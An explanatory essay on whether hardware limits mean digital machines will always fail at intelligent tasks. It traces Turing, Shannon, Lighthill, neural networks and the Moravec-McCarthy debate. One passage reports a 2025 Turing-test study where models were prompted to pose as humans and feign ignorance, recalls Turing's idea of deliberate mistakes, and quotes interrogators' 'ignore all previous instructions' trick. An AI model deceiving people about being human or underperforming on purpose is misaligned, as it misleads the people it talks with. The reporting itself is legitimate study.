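# Are the Hardware Limits of Digital Machines Permanent? What the Record Says About Claims That AI Will Always Fail

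## What it means to say that digital machines will always fail

A digital machine moves between distinct states under fixed rules. Ordinary computers, phones, pocket calculators and the data centres behind current AI systems are all digital machines. Since about 1950, when electronic computers were new, critics have argued that these machines will never be intelligent, or will never do some particular thing that people do. Many of these arguments are about the hardware, which critics say is too small or too slow, does one thing at a time, uses too much power, or works in steps while a brain works continuously.

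A complaint about the limits of a given year's computers is easy to check, and many were accurate when critics made them. The claim that digital machines will always fail is harder to check because it includes machines that nobody has designed yet, built from parts that nobody has invented. Inspecting existing machines cannot settle it.

### Digital machines and their parts

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing gave the classic description of digital machines as ones that jump from one definite state to another. He conceded that, strictly speaking, no such machines exist, because everything physical moves continuously. A light switch, for example, passes through positions between on and off, though people can ignore them for most purposes.

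His example was a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it, with a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. A small table gives the wheel's next position:

| | Wheel now at 1 | Wheel now at 2 | Wheel now at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever free | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Lever holding | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Add that the lamp lights at position 3, and anyone with the table can predict everything the device will ever do.

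A computer is the same sort of thing with vastly more states. Turing divided it into a store, which holds numbers and instructions; an executive unit, which carries out single operations such as addition; and a control, which makes sure the machine follows the instructions in the right order. One instruction might be to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302. Another might be to jump to position 6707 if position 4505 contains a zero, and otherwise carry on. Jumps like this let the machine repeat instructions until some condition holds, so a short list of instructions can carry out a long computation. Turing measured a machine's storage by the base-two logarithm of its number of possible states, a unit now called the bit. The wheel holds about 1.6 bits. The computer then running at Manchester held about 165,000, or some 20 kilobytes.

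Hardware is the physical parts of a machine. Architecture is the way designers arrange those parts and divide the work among them. The program is the list of instructions in the machine's memory, and a user can replace it without changing the hardware. The three vary separately. Charles Babbage designed his nineteenth-century Analytical Engine to use wheels and cards, without electricity, and Turing still counted it as a digital computer, though about a hundred times slower than the Manchester machine. In the 1940s Turing and John von Neumann drew up different architectures for electronic computers. Turing's was more efficient, but von Neumann's was easier to program, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014).

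### Universality

A digital computer can use the clicking wheel's table to calculate what the wheel will do next. If the computer stores the table and the wheel's current position, and receives as input at each step whether the lever is holding the wheel, it can calculate exactly when the lamp lights. With a different table, the same computer can imitate a different machine. Universality is the property that one digital machine, given enough storage and time, can imitate any other.

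The idea goes back to a paper that Turing wrote in 1936, before any such computer existed. His friend David Champernowne thought a universal machine was impractical and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, said it would need the Albert Hall to house it. He may well have been right about a machine built with the telephone relays of the day. Electronic parts later made the machine smaller without changing the mathematics.

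In section 5 of the 1950 paper, Turing applied universality to the question "Can machines think?" He had already replaced that question with whether any imaginable digital computer would do well in the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. He then asked whether one particular computer, C, could play the game satisfactorily if engineers gave it adequate storage, made it suitably faster and supplied an appropriate program. The two questions have the same answer, because if any digital computer could play well, C could imitate it with these changes and so play well too.

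Storage and speed are matters of degree. When two machines are joined, for example, their combined storage is the sum of what each has. A critic who observes that a particular machine has too little storage has therefore found a shortage of a certain size. To conclude that digital machines will always fail, the critic has to show either that no amount of storage and speed would be enough, or that the amount needed is permanently out of reach.

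Some tasks require so much computation that buying a faster computer would not put them within reach. The standard example comes from the American mathematician Claude Shannon. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a player has around 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a move and its reply give about a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives about 10^120 variations. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its opening move by going through them all, though the division gives a figure closer to 10^106 years.

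Universality means that if some digital machine can do a task, then C can too, given the resources. It does not tell us whether any digital machine can do the task, and it applies only to digital machines, not to everything in nature. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an unlimited supply of paper tape, and Turing proved that his universal machine can compute whatever any other Turing machine can. He did not prove that a computer can imitate any rule-governed system, brains included, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* quotes several well-known philosophers who credited him with doing so. Whether a completed neuroscience will need functions that no Turing machine can compute is still an open question.

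### Kinds of limit

A component limit is a limit of the parts available at a given date, such as their memory size or switching speed. For example, a phone can't take another photograph when its storage is full, but a bigger memory chip would let it.

An architectural limit comes from how a machine's parts are arranged and disappears when they are arranged differently. A computer with a single processor has to switch between tasks, so an old PC may stutter through a film while it scans for viruses. With several processors of the same speed, it plays the film smoothly. Chip makers began adding processors in earnest after 2004, when, as Markov recounts, Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it packed too much power into too small a space to cool conveniently. They kept clock speeds roughly constant and put more processors on each chip.

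A fundamental limit follows from physics or mathematics and applies to every machine of a given kind, however engineers build it. For example, London and Sydney are about 17,000 kilometres apart, and light takes about 57 milliseconds to cover that distance, so no equipment can reduce the wait for a reply on a video call between them to less than about 114 milliseconds. A mathematical example is that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Tamburrini (1998), in *Turing machines*, notes that people read such results as absolute limitations of computing agents, a reading that relies on Turing's thesis that his machines capture every step-by-step procedure.

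A fundamental limit doesn't necessarily put machines at a disadvantage to people, because it may apply to both. The speed of light, for example, limits signals in nerves as well as in circuits. Turing pointed out that his opponents had only stated, without any sort of proof, that the mathematical limits on machines don't apply to the human intellect.

### The argument in three premises

Most arguments that digital machines will always fail come down to the following form, whatever their authors put in place of the letters.

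1. Machines of class K do not now have resource or property R. (The lack premise.)
2. No machine of class K will ever have R. (The permanence premise.)
3. Nothing can do task T without R. (The need premise.)

Therefore no machine of class K will ever do T.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The permanence and need premises are enough to yield the conclusion. The lack premise is included because it is usually the one with evidence behind it, and because people tend to go from "they don't have it" to "they never will" without noticing the step. Turing listed things that critics said no one would ever make a machine do, such as telling right from wrong and enjoying strawberries and cream. He remarked that the critics usually offered no support, and he suspected that they were generalising from the small, single-purpose machines they had seen.

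Pocket calculators are a good test case. Let K be pocket calculators, T be skilful chess, and R be enough storage to hold a chess position. Shannon coded each square of the board as one of 13 values, one for an empty square and twelve for the kinds of piece. Coding all 64 squares this way takes a 72-digit number. A cheap calculator stores two or three numbers of eight or ten digits each, so the lack premise is true. The need premise also looks safe, since a machine that cannot record where the pieces stand cannot choose a good move.

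The argument then depends on whether the limit is permanent, which depends on what "pocket calculator" means. If it means a device with exactly those parts, the premise is true by definition but uninformative, because any device with more storage no longer belongs to the class. If it means any calculating machine that fits in a pocket, the premise is false, because a phone fits in a pocket and plays strong chess. It is a mistake to establish the premise for the narrow class and then draw the conclusion for the wide one.

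If the task stays the same but R becomes the ability to follow every variation to the end of the game, the need premise is the one that fails. The lack premise is true of calculators and of every other machine, and with 10^120 variations, the permanence premise is about as secure as such premises get. Shannon distinguished perfect chess, which he thought quite impractical, from legal chess, which is trivial to program, and from skilful chess, which was his goal. For skilful play he proposed a rough score for any position: nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, with small adjustments for factors such as weak pawns and freedom of movement. The program searches a few moves ahead and picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent always makes the most damaging reply.

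A chess program does not need much speed to win some games against people. According to the chronology in UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), an early program, MacHack 6, entered four amateur tournaments while evaluating about ten positions a second. Its record was poor, with 3 wins, 3 draws and 12 losses. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined some 200 million positions a second and still came nowhere near examining every possible position.

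The need premise can fail even when the limit comes from physics. Light of a given wavelength cannot be focused to a spot below a certain size, which is about 69 nanometres for the 193-nanometre lasers used in chip making. Markov describes how manufacturers still used those lasers for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations of chips, and later for 14. They distorted the stencil that the light passes through so that the blurred image had the shape they wanted. This worked without changing the optics because making small features did not require a sharp image of the stencil.

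A need premise also can't be tested until somebody says what would count as failing. Shannon describes the Maelzel Automaton, a supposed chess-playing machine exhibited in the nineteenth century. Edgar Allan Poe argued that a person must be hiding inside, because the Automaton sometimes lost and a true machine would always win. He was right about the person, but he wrongly assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that wins occasionally. He therefore counted any loss as a failure, although skilful chess doesn't require winning every game.

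### Three claims that sound alike

"Machines can't do T" may mean that no present machine does T. A fair test can settle that for the machines tested, but the result goes out of date as soon as somebody builds another machine. TheSentence may instead mean that no machine of a certain design will do T, such as a single-processor computer or a program that looks up stored answers. The evidence then has to concern the design. It can be very good, sometimes a proof, but it doesn't apply to other designs. Or the sentence may mean that no digital machine will ever do T, whatever its arrangement, parts or program. This is a class-wide claim, meaning a claim that no machine of a stated kind will ever do a stated thing. It is the only one of the three that requires the permanence premise at full strength, and a single digital machine that does T would refute it.

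Turing said that he was not asking whether the computers available in 1950 would do well in the imitation game, so he could have granted that they would do badly without weakening his argument. Later writers have often been less clear about the scope of their claims. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) discusses critics, including the researchers Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who hold that specific current algorithms lack something crucial for general intelligence or understanding. Such a criticism can be evidence that every digital approach will run into similar trouble, but it can equally be a reason to try another digital approach, in which case it doesn't support the claim that digital machines will always fail. The paper also separates objections that success is improbable from objections that it is strictly impossible. It draws this distinction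 for arguments about consciousness, but the distinction is just as useful for arguments about tasks, because critics with good evidence that success is improbable often write that it is impossible.

### Failing at a task and lacking consciousness

The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no one could agree that machine equals brain until a machine wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". His condition concerns why the sonnet was written, so a machine could produce the same sonnet word for word and still not meet it. Turing, who quoted the passage, acknowledged that there is something mysterious about consciousness, but he did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before asking how well a machine could play the imitation game.

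Campero and colleagues define consciousness as there being something it is like to be the system in question, and they note that two programs can sort the same list by quite different methods. A person may therefore hold that the method or the material matters for consciousness while granting that the results are identical. Whether digital hardware could support consciousness is a separate dispute. An argument that it could not support consciousness would be an argument about failure only if it included a need premise, namely that nothing can do the task without being conscious. That premise would require evidence about the task, which for Jefferson's sonnet would have to be something missing from the poem.

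## Turing's reply to objections drawn from small machines, and the record since

In 1950 Turing used the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities" for claims about machines of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". People had said this of telling right from wrong, enjoying strawberries and cream, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

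Turing replied that the critics were generalising by induction from the machines they had seen. He compared them to English children, most of whom decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The children have heard many people speak, but nearly all of them in one country.

Turing also explained how the sample was skewed. Many of the limitations people had noticed came from very small storage, and until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare. A machine with so little storage can hold only a short list of instructions, so it can't do many different things. To Turing, the complaint that machines lack diversity of behaviour just meant that they can't have much storage. Storage capacity is a component limit, and engineers were already raising it.

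Turing took a similar view of Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Babbage's Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything. The physicist Douglas Hartree commented in 1949 that her remark left open whether someone could build equipment that thinks for itself, though the machines of her time did not seem to. Turing agreed with Hartree. Lovelace had evidence that machines lacked this ability, but no evidence that they always would.

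If this reply works, it removes the critic's evidence but doesn't show that a machine can do X. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments of a positive kind. The reply also works better for some values of X than for others. In *Can Machines Think?*, an early response to Turing, the philosopher Mays pointed out that most of the items on the list are psychological terms or value judgements. Enjoying strawberries and cream means having a private feeling, and nobody would expect a bigger store to settle whether a machine has one. But an observer can test whether a machine learns from experience or uses words properly, and it plainly needs storage to do either.

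Mays had a hardware objection too. Turing had asked whether a computer with enough storage and speed could play the imitation game. Mays replied that there is no logical reason why an elephant shouldn't have wings, but there may be important physical reasons. He believed engineers were already finding an optimum limit to the size of computing machines, though he said he might be mistaken. If so, a brain-imitating computer as large as the Empire State Building and powered by Niagara Falls would remain a subject for science fiction magazines.

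Mays was right that we can imagine a machine that we cannot build. But the machines whose size worried him used valves, which are bulky, run hot and burn out. Over the next two decades engineers replaced valves with transistors and then put many transistors on one chip. Mays mistook a limit on valve machines for a possible limit on computing machines, which is the kind of induction Turing was complaining about.

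### Turing's own forecast

Turing made a forecast specific enough to test. He believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 bits to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

Turing based his storage figure on the brain. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, and he leaned towards the low end. He thought that people use only a very small fraction of it for the higher kinds of thinking and most of the rest for retaining visual impressions, so he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9 bits, at any rate against a blind man. For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits. A store of 10^7 bits was already practicable in 1950,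 so reaching 10^9 required a hundredfold increase.

Turing thought the machines probably did not need to be faster. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, which left a margin for inefficiency. The engineering would therefore probably be adequate, and the problem was mainly programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years would produce about 1.1 billion digits, roughly enough to fill the store, if none of their work was discarded. He wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it.

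Computers reached the storage capacity Turing predicted by the date he gave. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, and ordinary home computers had larger hard disks than that by the early 1990s and about that much working memory by around 2000. But no machine passed the test in 2000 or for years afterwards.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a version close to Turing's description. For up to five minutes, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then said which one was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each played eight rounds, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. Three of the machines were large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts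 of writing. The fourth was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. Some of the models received a prompt to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

The table gives each machine's win rate, which is how often the interrogator picked it as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
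| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50 per cent, meaning that interrogators could not reliably tell it from the person. Both models with the persona prompt passed, and interrogators chose one of them, GPT-4.5, over the real person nearly three times out of four. Turing's bar of 30 per cent is much lower, perhaps too low to be interesting. ELIZA came within three points of it among the Prolific participants, partly because some of them thought an AI would never be so rude.

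The interrogations were not very demanding. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The few who said something bizarre, or tried a standard trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, were right more often. Jones and Bergen suggest that longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for accuracy would make the test harder. They regard it as a test of how humanlike a machine is rather than a direct test of intelligence.

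Critics told Turing that an interrogator could identify a machine by its extreme accuracy in arithmetic. He answered that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. Similarly, the persona prompt in 2025 instructed the models not to have, or pretend to have, expansive knowledge of the world. Interrogators who judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something were among the most likely to be right.

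Turing was therefore right that a digital machine could do this, though the date he predicted was about 25 years too early. His hardware estimates were too low for the method that eventually worked. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Storing them at one bit each would take over 400 times the storage he estimated, and at the more usual 16 bits, about 6,500 times. His view that speed was sufficient looks worse. A model of this type does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 800 billion operations, for each word or piece of a word it produces. At a thousand operations a second, roughly the speed of computers in 1950, the first word or piece of a word would take about 25 years.

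The experiment shows what size was enough to pass, but a much smaller program might pass too. Turing was also broadly right about programming. Nobody wrote 405 billion numbers by hand. The people who built these models trained them on text, which is much closer to educating a child machine than to employing sixty programmers for fifty years. He didn't foresee how much computing the education would take.

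### Chess

Chess is easier to score than conversation because the winner is clear. Early on, Shannon estimated that the game had 10^120 variations. He called the estimate conservative because players usually resign after about 40 moves a side, while the machine would have to calculate on to checkmate. He also considered giving the machine a dictionary of the right move for every possible position, but he put the number of positions at roughly 10^43, so that was hopeless too.

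Both numbers are still obstacles to perfect chess by brute force. To play skilfully, a machine has to look far enough ahead and judge the positions it reaches. Shannon used an exchange of queens to show how that judgement can go wrong. If the program counts the pieces just after White takes Black's queen, White seems to be winning easily, although Black is about to take White's queen in return. The program therefore has to follow a sequence of captures until the position is quiet before it counts.

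Looking ahead in chess takes a lot of computation, and early programmers considered two ways to limit it. In Shannon's terms, a type A program examines every variation to a fixed depth, while a type B program examines only the moves that look important. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, Shannon and other early programmers favoured type B, which saves a lot of work but can miss a serious threat that doesn't look important. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, from the 1970s, the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that programs usually made mistakes because they had not examined a line of play, and less often because they had misjudged the final position.

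Alpha-beta search made type A programs practical. Several people, including McCarthy, devised versions of it in the 1950s. Shannon has a small example that shows how it works, although he didn't use the method himself. White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine final positions to score. If Black always picks the reply that is worst for White, White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

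A program can find this without scoring all nine positions. Suppose it has scored all three replies to White's first move and found that White can be sure of +1. The first reply it scores to the second move gives −7. It can skip the other two replies, even though one may be better still for Black, because White will not choose a move that allows −7 over one that guarantees +1. If it also scores the −6 reply to White's third move first, it will have scored 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 positions instead of 9 and reached the same answer.

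The saving grows quickly with depth. Suppose each side has 35 legal moves and the program searches eight moves ahead, four by each player. A full search scores 35^8 positions, or about 2.25 trillion. In the best case, alpha-beta scores only 2 × 35^4 − 1, or about 3 million. To show that White can get at least a certain score, the program has to consider all of Black's options but only one good answer to each, which takes 35^4 positions. Showing that White can't get more takes another 35^4, for all of White's options and one good answer by Black to each. One position is in both sets, which is why the formula subtracts 1.

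At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second, the full search would take a little over three hours and the best case about 0.015 seconds. No program quite reaches the best case, because it would have to try the best move first every time, and a program that already knew the best move would not need to search. But programs can guess well, for example by trying captures first or by using the results of a shallower search.

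Alpha-beta also makes faster hardware more useful. A computer 35 times as fast can look one move further ahead in the same time with a full search, and two moves further with alpha-beta at its best. Deep Blue was about 20 million times as fast as the early program MacHack 6. That extra speed adds fewer than five moves, counting both players, to a full search, but more than nine with alpha-beta.

Type B programs remained the most popular until the 1970s. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, type A programs then became stronger because they had enough processing power and more efficient algorithms. In 1983 Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories, became the first machine to earn the United States Chess Federation's master title. Deep Blue lost its first match to Kasparov in 1996, and an improved version won the 1997 match 3.5 to 2.5.

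Belle and Deep Blue both used circuits designed specially for chess, and Deep Blue had 480 chess chips working in parallel. Shannon had described the idea in 1950. He wrote that a computer would ideally have a "chess organ" in place of its arithmetic unit, which would make it much faster, but that the cost of computers seemed to rule this out. This particular limit was therefore financial, and it lasted until a company decided to pay for the hardware.

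McCarthy, an optimist, was arguably the person most wrong about chess. He wrote that master-level play would require more than better searching. Programs would have to recognise patterns that players think of as chess ideas, such as how to use a passed pawn and a rook on the seventh rank together, and they would probably have to divide a position into separate problems and combine the answers. This claim about what chess required turned out to be mostly false. Deep Blue's designers, with the help of grandmasters, did put a great deal of chess knowledge into the way it scored positions, but it had nothing like the general ability McCarthy described. He also bet £250 that programs would improve enough by 1978 to beat the Scottish player David Levy, and lost when Levy beat the best program of the day.

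Perfect chess is still infeasible to compute. Even in the best case, alpha-beta pruning would reduce the 10^120 variations to about 2 × 10^60, which would take Deep Blue more than 10^44 years to search.

### The combinatorial explosion

McCarthy's review replied to the best-known official verdict against AI. In 1972 the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, had a growing number of applications for AI research and asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, for an outside opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, early the next year with comments from other scientists.

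Lighthill found disappointment throughout the field and singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of items. Ten facts make 120 groups of three, and a thousand facts make about 166 million. A program that looks for a proof by trying combinations of known statements therefore slows down drastically as the statements become more numerous or the proofs get longer. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving, the explosion had rapidly cancelled out any advantages from increases in computer power.

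This is a more serious objection than a complaint about small storage, because it implies that better hardware won't help. For methods that try every combination, it is correct and always will be. If each extra step in a proof multiplies the work by ten, a computer a million times faster can reach only six steps further.

McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. Lighthill instead took a heuristic to be knowledge that a program borrows from human experience, so when researchers told him that only heuristic methods worked, he counted it as a serious setback for the more ambitious claims about AI. He wrote that in chess programs the intelligence came from the people who devised the formula for scoring positions, and that the computer contributed speed and reliability.

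Lighthill was right about the formulas of 1972, but alpha-beta search greatly reduces the combinatorial explosion without using any chess knowledge. The human formulas also proved unnecessary. Lighthill had reported that nobody at the time considered learning programs applicable to computer chess. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess, learned to judge positions by playing against itself, and beat the strongest conventional program.

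Speech recognition shows another way to avoid the combinatorial explosion. Lighthill thought programs could learn to recognise words from more and more speakers only if the vocabulary was exceedingly small, such as the ten digits, and he blamed the explosion for this limit. With a vocabulary of just 100 words there are 10^20 possible ten-word sentences, and no computer could compare a recording with each of them. But suppose the program scores each word by how well it fits the sound and how often it follows the word before it. Then, at each place in the sentence, the program needs to remember only the best sequence ending in each of the 100 words. To add a word, it tries 100 continuations of each of the 100 sequences, which takes 10,000 comparisons. The whole sentence takes about 90,000, and the program is still certain to find the highest-scoring of the 10^20 sentences. Speech researchers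 were starting to use such methods in the 1970s. By 1997 people could buy software that took dictation at normal speed with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words.

Lighthill's specific judgements have a mixed record. Recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach" to him, but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. He noted that chess masters easily beat the best programs, which stopped being true within his lifetime. He correctly dismissed two predictions sent to him by letter by respected scientists, that machines might have an all-purpose intelligence on a human scale in the 1980s and that they would exceed human intelligence by 2000. He also reported that those who had studied the work generally concluded it was unrealistic to expect general learning systems with a large knowledge base in the twentieth century, and none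 appeared.

Lighthill limited his forecast to the twentieth century because he considered speculation beyond it too uncertain to be worth mentioning, so he never claimed that digital machines as a class would always fail at something. He was similarly careful about Terry Winograd's program, which impressed many people at the time. It could hold a typed conversation about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, but it ran slowly even on a large computer. Lighthill said that the combinatorial explosion would severely hinder any extension of the program's methods to a much wider range of subjects. Nobody did extend them very far. The programs that now converse about almost anything learn from text and have little in common with Winograd's.

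In his survey in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), Lighthill mentions limited computer power among the reasons why robots of the time worked only in toy worlds such as chessboards and table tops. The roboticist Hans Moravec later argued much more strongly that researchers had been short of computing power all along. An introduction to a later copy of the report describes a dispute over the DEC-10, an American computer that researchers in Edinburgh had been pressing for and that most AI researchers in the United States used.

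They were asking at a bad time. The same introduction describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among the British academic establishment, including the funding body, that lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme came after a review meeting in September 1982. So in Britain the verdict probably helped prolong the disappointment it described. But it can't explain why general learning systems didn't appear elsewhere, since American researchers had more money and the computers they wanted.

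### Neural networks and graphics processors

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells and joined by connections of adjustable strength. To train one, a computer shows it an example, compares its output with the right answer, changes all the strengths slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. This method produced the language models that passed the imitation game, though for decades most people in AI expected little from it.

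McCarthy was one of them. He discussed a proposal by the psychologist Donald Hebb that groups of nerve cells learn by strengthening the connections between them. He wrote that, after twenty years of attempts to get machines to learn, it was implausible that such groups would learn much unless somebody added more organisation. This was reasonable, because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had recently published proofs about what certain simple networks cannot do, and nobody had a good general way to train a network with several layers of units. The additional organisation came in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a procedure for working out how much each connection in a layered network contributed to the error.

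Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton later recalled that by the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on neural networks, and that many thought training would get stuck at poor solutions. Training a large network was also extremely slow. A network with millions of connections needs millions of multiplications for every example, and ordinary processors do only a few at a time, even though most of the multiplications could be done simultaneously.

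Video games had meanwhile created a market for graphics processors, chips that do many multiplications at once. Drawing a scene requires the same arithmetic for a huge number of points on the screen, and training a neural network requires similar arithmetic. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford University reported that a graphics processor could train some large networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary two-core processor.

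In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto produced the result that changed people's minds. They entered an annual competition in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, such as particular breeds of dog, with five guesses per picture. Their network, now known as AlexNet, missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry.

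AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable numbers, and its designers trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs. They used two gaming graphics cards that cost around 500 dollars each. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they put half of it on each card and let the halves exchange information only at certain layers. Training took five to six days. If an ordinary processor had been 70 times slower, training would have taken about a year, and the team would have had to wait that long to learn whether a design change helped.

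LeCun and his colleagues had already used AlexNet's general type of network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and their well-known 1998 version had about 60,000 adjustable numbers, a thousandth as many as AlexNet. Hardware was only one reason for AlexNet's success. The Toronto team used a simpler rule for how each unit responds to its inputs, which made training several times faster, and they randomly switched off units during training so that the network could not rely too much on any of them. They also needed the photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had spent years collecting and paying people on the internet to label.

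IBM designed and built its own chips to win a chess match. The Toronto researchers could buy the graphics chips for their neural network in a shop, because people who wanted better-looking games had already paid for the development. Companies began spending very large sums after the Toronto result persuaded them that bigger networks would be worth the expense.

### The cases compared

| Barrier | Who described it | Kind of limit | How long it stood | What removed it |
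|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little storage for varied behaviour | Critics whom Turing answered in 1950 | Component | 10^9 bits were ordinary by the 1990s; a machine passed the imitation game in 2025 | More and faster parts, training methods and money |
| Computers can't grow large enough to imitate a brain | Mays, as a conjecture, soon after 1950 | Component | Until transistors and chips replaced valves, over about two decades | Smaller and cooler parts |
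| Following every line of chess to the end | Shannon, 1950 | Fundamental for exhaustive search | Still stands | Nothing, but skilful play doesn't need it |
| Master-level chess | McCarthy, who expected it to need new ideas | Mostly component and architectural | About a decade to master level, and until 1997 to beat the world champion | Alpha-beta search, faster parts, parallel chess chips and IBM's money |
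| The combinatorial explosion | Lighthill, 1973 | Fundamental for methods that try every combination | Still stands for those methods; speech and handwriting took about 25 years | Better methods first, then faster parts |
| Large neural networks are impractical to train | Many machine-learning researchers in the 1990s and 2000s | Component and architectural | From 1986, when backpropagation became popular, to 2012 | Many processors in parallel, labelled photographs and better methods, with little spent on hardware |

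## Whether hardware or ideas held AI back

Engineers overcame most of the component limits in the table above, but that doesn't guarantee that AI will succeed unless hardware was the only thing holding it back. If researchers also didn't know what to program, faster computers alone would not have been enough.

Hans Moravec and John McCarthy, both at Stanford University's AI laboratory, disagreed in 1976 about what held AI back. Moravec, a graduate student working on a robot cart that steered by television camera, thought the laboratory's computer was about a million times too slow. McCarthy, his adviser, thought AI mainly lacked ideas.

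### Moravec's calculation

The PDP-10, the standard machine for AI research at the time, ran at a little under one million instructions per second (MIPS). Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared it with human vision because biologists understood the first layers of nerve cells behind the eye fairly well. These cells do simple jobs, such as picking out edges, across the whole image at once.

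The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated an image as a million points. He estimated that the visual part of the brain is about a thousand times as thick as a layer of cells that performs one simple operation, and assumed that it performs about a thousand such operations on each image. The eye handles about ten images a second, which makes about 10,000 whole-image operations a second.

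The PDP-10 needed at least 10 seconds to do one of these operations on a picture of 256 × 256 points, even with a carefully hand-written program. A picture of a million points is about 16 times as big, so the same operation would take about 160 seconds. Human vision does 10,000 operations a second, which makes it about 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times as fast.

Moravec then cut his estimate by a factor of ten, because a program needn't apply every operation to every part of every picture. That left 160,000 PDP-10s, which he rounded down to 100,000.

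The least certain number is the thousand operations, because nobody knew whether the deeper layers of the brain do as much computation as the ones near the eye. Moravec also estimated the power of the whole nervous system by assuming that 40 billion nerve cells can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, and got about a million times the PDP-10's maximum. This is a generous estimate of the brain's power because it counts every possible switch as useful computation.

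He compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it, just as animals show that intelligence is possible. He wrote that flight is heartbreakingly difficult with too little power for the weight, but that with enough power even a shingle will fly, and people can refine the aerodynamics once they have bad aeroplanes to learn from. He believed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and were spending their time looking for solutions that needed less computing power and might not exist.

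The history of flight supports his argument less than he thought. In December 1903 Samuel Langley's full-sized aeroplane, which had a 52-horsepower engine, crashed into the Potomac River for the second time. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower. They had spent years working out how to control an aeroplane and how to shape its wings and propellers. But they also needed a light petrol engine, which was not available fifty years earlier.

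### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy replied within three weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). Moravec was asking for a million times more computing power, but McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time could produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times more. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. Yet he accepted that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase".

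These views are consistent, because the best possible program might run on a small computer while the first program anyone finds needs a big one.

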